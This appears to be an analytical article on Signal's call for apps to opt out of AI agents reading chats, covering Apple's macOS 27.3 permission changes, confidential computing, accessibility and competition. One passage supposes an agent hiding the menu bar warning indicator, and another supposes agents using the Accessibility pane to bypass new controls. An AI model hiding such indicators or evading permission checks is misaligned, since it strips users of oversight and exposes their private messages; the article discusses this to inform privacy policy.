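Suppose Bob buys a new Mac with macOS 27.3 and installs Muse. If he lets it control Mail but not Signal, Muse should be unable to open Signal and scroll through his chat with Alice. It may still be able to capture the screen while he has the chat open, since Macs have had a separate permission for screen recording. Nobody has published a repeat of the Reuters test with the new controls.

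Bob makes this choice in the system settings, and Signal can't stop him from overriding the protections for convenience. Apple's change therefore goes some way towards the tools Whittaker wants against third-party agents, but it doesn't let developers opt out.

The settings in the test version were also confusing. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, looked for the list of apps that Apple's announcement described and didn't find one. Instead, the user had to click a plus button, pick the agent and then pick the apps it could "control", a word that another pane also used for a different permission. The Accessibility pane still described programs that control apps "as if they were you", although Apple now intends that pane for assistive software. If Apple's approval process didn't keep agents out of that pane, they could keep using the route that the split is supposed to close.

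Some people want fewer controls. The developer Peter Steinberger, whom Tsai quotes, mocked the change in an imaginary exchange where people ask for fewer alerts, so that agents can work on a Mac without "constant babysitting", and Apple responds with new ones. Steinberger uses a Mac with no private data for the warnings to protect. Testers also disliked the menu bar indicator, which stayed on for harmless tools that arrange windows. The site 9to5Mac soon published a command that hides it. An agent with permission to run commands could perhaps hide the indicator too, which would remove the warning for the people most likely to be exposed.

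Apple was still revising the controls in December. The next test version introduced Private Folders, which, Pandey reports, lets an app request specific sensitive folders. That seems to answer Tsai's complaint that apps couldn't name the folders they needed, but perhaps not the further complaint that apps can't find out which folders the user has allowed. Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* that the request also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach. Someone who would ignore a general privacy warning might hesitate on seeing that an app could reach 40,000 messages.

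### Confidential computing

Apple and Google also address worries about AI and private data with confidential computing, which means processing data on servers built so that their operator can't read it. Many requests need a bigger model than a phone can run, so the phone has to send data to a server.

Apple introduced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The phone encrypts a request so that only particular servers can decrypt it. Apple says those servers use the data only to answer the request and don't keep it, and that its own staff can't access it. To let outsiders check this, Apple publishes the software the servers run, and the phone won't send data to any server that can't prove it is running a published version. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 and says that even Google can't see the data the system processes.

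This is a much better offer than an ordinary privacy policy, which a company can break without anyone noticing. Here the phone runs a technical check before it sends anything. If the systems work as described, messages that pass through them don't end up in a database that the company's employees, or a thief with an employee's password, can read.

Whittaker replies that such systems are not a complete solution, because they let the providers decide how far any privacy guarantee goes. The post doesn't develop the argument, but an example can illustrate it. If Bob asks an assistant to summarise his chat with Alice, the provider has already decided that the assistant may read Signal. It also decides whether the request goes to the confidential servers or to ordinary ones, what the approved software does with Alice's words, and whether the phone saves the summary. Confidential computing protects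 the text only while it is on the confidential servers.

EFF's findings from before Siri AI came out support the point about ordinary servers. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, could use Private Cloud Compute, but Siri had nothing similar at the time. When people dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the text went to Apple's servers, although Apple said it didn't store the transcript unless they had opted in. By default, Google kept people's Gemini activity, let staff review it and used it for training. Even with the history turned off, it kept conversations for 72 hours, and EFF saw no technical barrier to Google reading them. Both companies may well protect this data better now, but they could weaken those protections later without Alice's or Signal's agreement.

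Processing data only on the phone would avoid sending it to servers. EFF wants an "on-device only" mode, which Samsung already offers. But Signal warned in 2025 that a model running on the user's own device isn't necessarily safe. With the right permissions, it could go through the user's files and build a profile for advertisers.

One fair reply to Signal is that it uses a form of confidential computing itself, to find out which of a user's phone contacts have Signal without its servers reading the address book. Its users also have to trust it not to weaken the app in an update, and iPhone users already rely on Apple not to spy on the screen. But Signal's users chose it for its privacy guarantee, whereas Alice never chose Bob's assistant. Whittaker is right that confidential servers don't give Signal any control over access. They do reduce the harm once an assistant has read a chat, so a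 user choosing between two assistants should prefer one that uses them.

### Screen readers and other aids

An opt-out could hurt people who depend on assistive software, because a crude block on agents would also stop screen readers. In 2025, Signal complained that people who care about privacy shouldn't have to sacrifice accessibility for the sake of AI.

Android's marker and Apple's entitlement offer a way around the problem by trying to separate assistive programs from others. They work well for traditional screen readers, but some people use an AI agent as their aid. Someone who can't use their hands might have an agent open Signal and send a message, and a blind person might ask an AI model to describe a photo from a friend. Whittaker contrasts agents with the "actual people" for whom accessibility settings exist, but in these cases those people are the ones using the agents.

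The system could let users make an exception for one named tool. That would help people who need the tool, but Meta could then encourage every new user to exempt Muse during setup, which is roughly the situation Whittaker complains about. If Apple or Google approved assistive tools instead, fewer people would expose their chats by accident. But the developer of an unusual aid would need the company's permission, and a refusal could leave a disabled user without it. This harm would be easy to underrate because it would affect few people.

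### Users who want an agent to read their chats

Bob may want an assistant to find the address Alice sent him last week. Signal wouldn't try to stop him from copying it out by hand or reading it aloud to the assistant. It seems excessive for an app's maker to forbid him from giving the same task to software on his own phone.

Whittaker's post doesn't say whether users should be able to reverse a developer's opt-out. Signal lets users turn off its screenshot block, so it would probably accept an opt-out that works the same way, on by default and reversible after a warning. Alice would still depend on Bob's choice, but she would be safe from an assistant he had never thought about. That protection would have helped the Meta employee's sister.

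A switch with no override would be more dangerous if other companies used it. A shop could stop agents from comparing its prices, and a bank could make it harder for customers to analyse their own spending. Some companies already want such control. The Record, the news site Smalley writes for, reported in November that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. The operating system could reserve the switch for messaging and health apps, but Apple or Google would then decide which apps qualify. Letting the user overrule the developer is simpler and solves most of the problem.

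### Rival agents

Apple and Google could also use privacy controls to hold back competitors. A rule that keeps Muse out of Signal protects Alice, but it also makes Muse less useful than an assistant that comes with the phone. If Apple exempts Siri from the new hurdles on the Mac, as Heer expects, Siri could see a person's data without any setup. Heer asks why most people would then approve a frightening request from a rival, especially as Apple is reportedly working to make Siri more of an agent.

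Viticci (2026) is more hopeful in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, arguing that people may be more willing to install an agent if they can confine it to certain folders, provided that companies such as Meta and OpenAI support the new settings. Both effects are plausible, since someone who wants help with a folder of invoices gains from the change, while an agent that needs access to everything will compare less favorably with Siri.

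Signal's main demand avoids part of this problem because it targets the operating system companies' own agents. If an opt-out restricted Siri AI and Gemini as strictly as Muse, it would give Apple and Google no advantage inside Signal. If it restricted only other companies' agents, it would protect Apple's and Google's business at least as much as anyone's privacy.

App makers could also misuse the opt-out. Meta could block Siri AI and Gemini from WhatsApp while still connecting it to Muse, its own agent. An operating system can't easily prevent this, because a company can program its app to share data directly with its agent. This risk is a reason to let users reverse the opt-out, but it doesn't justify denying one to Signal, which has no agent to favour.

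### What the companies have said

None of the three companies gave Smalley a comment on Signal's announcement. But Whittaker wrote in her post that Signal is "cautiously optimistic" because some operating system makers, "like Google and Apple", are discussing with it how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps. Signal hoped to have more to share soon.

These accounts are compatible, since companies often refuse to comment on ongoing talks. But only Signal has described the talks, and it hasn't said whether either company has offered a developer opt-out. Neither Signal nor the companies had announced a result by early December.

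Whittaker doesn't name Microsoft among the companies in talks, and Signal's relations with it may be worse. In June, she told Bloomberg that agents of the kind Microsoft promotes amount to a new form of surveillance infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. By then, Microsoft had had a year to answer Signal's request for a proper way to keep an app out of Recall. Whittaker's November post still counts it among the companies that don't provide one.

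Apple's changes to the Mac are the most concrete progress so far, but Apple announced them seven weeks before Signal's post, so they can't be a response to it. They also don't affect Siri AI. Apple's only published concession on Siri AI is Excluded Apps, which each user has to find and set.
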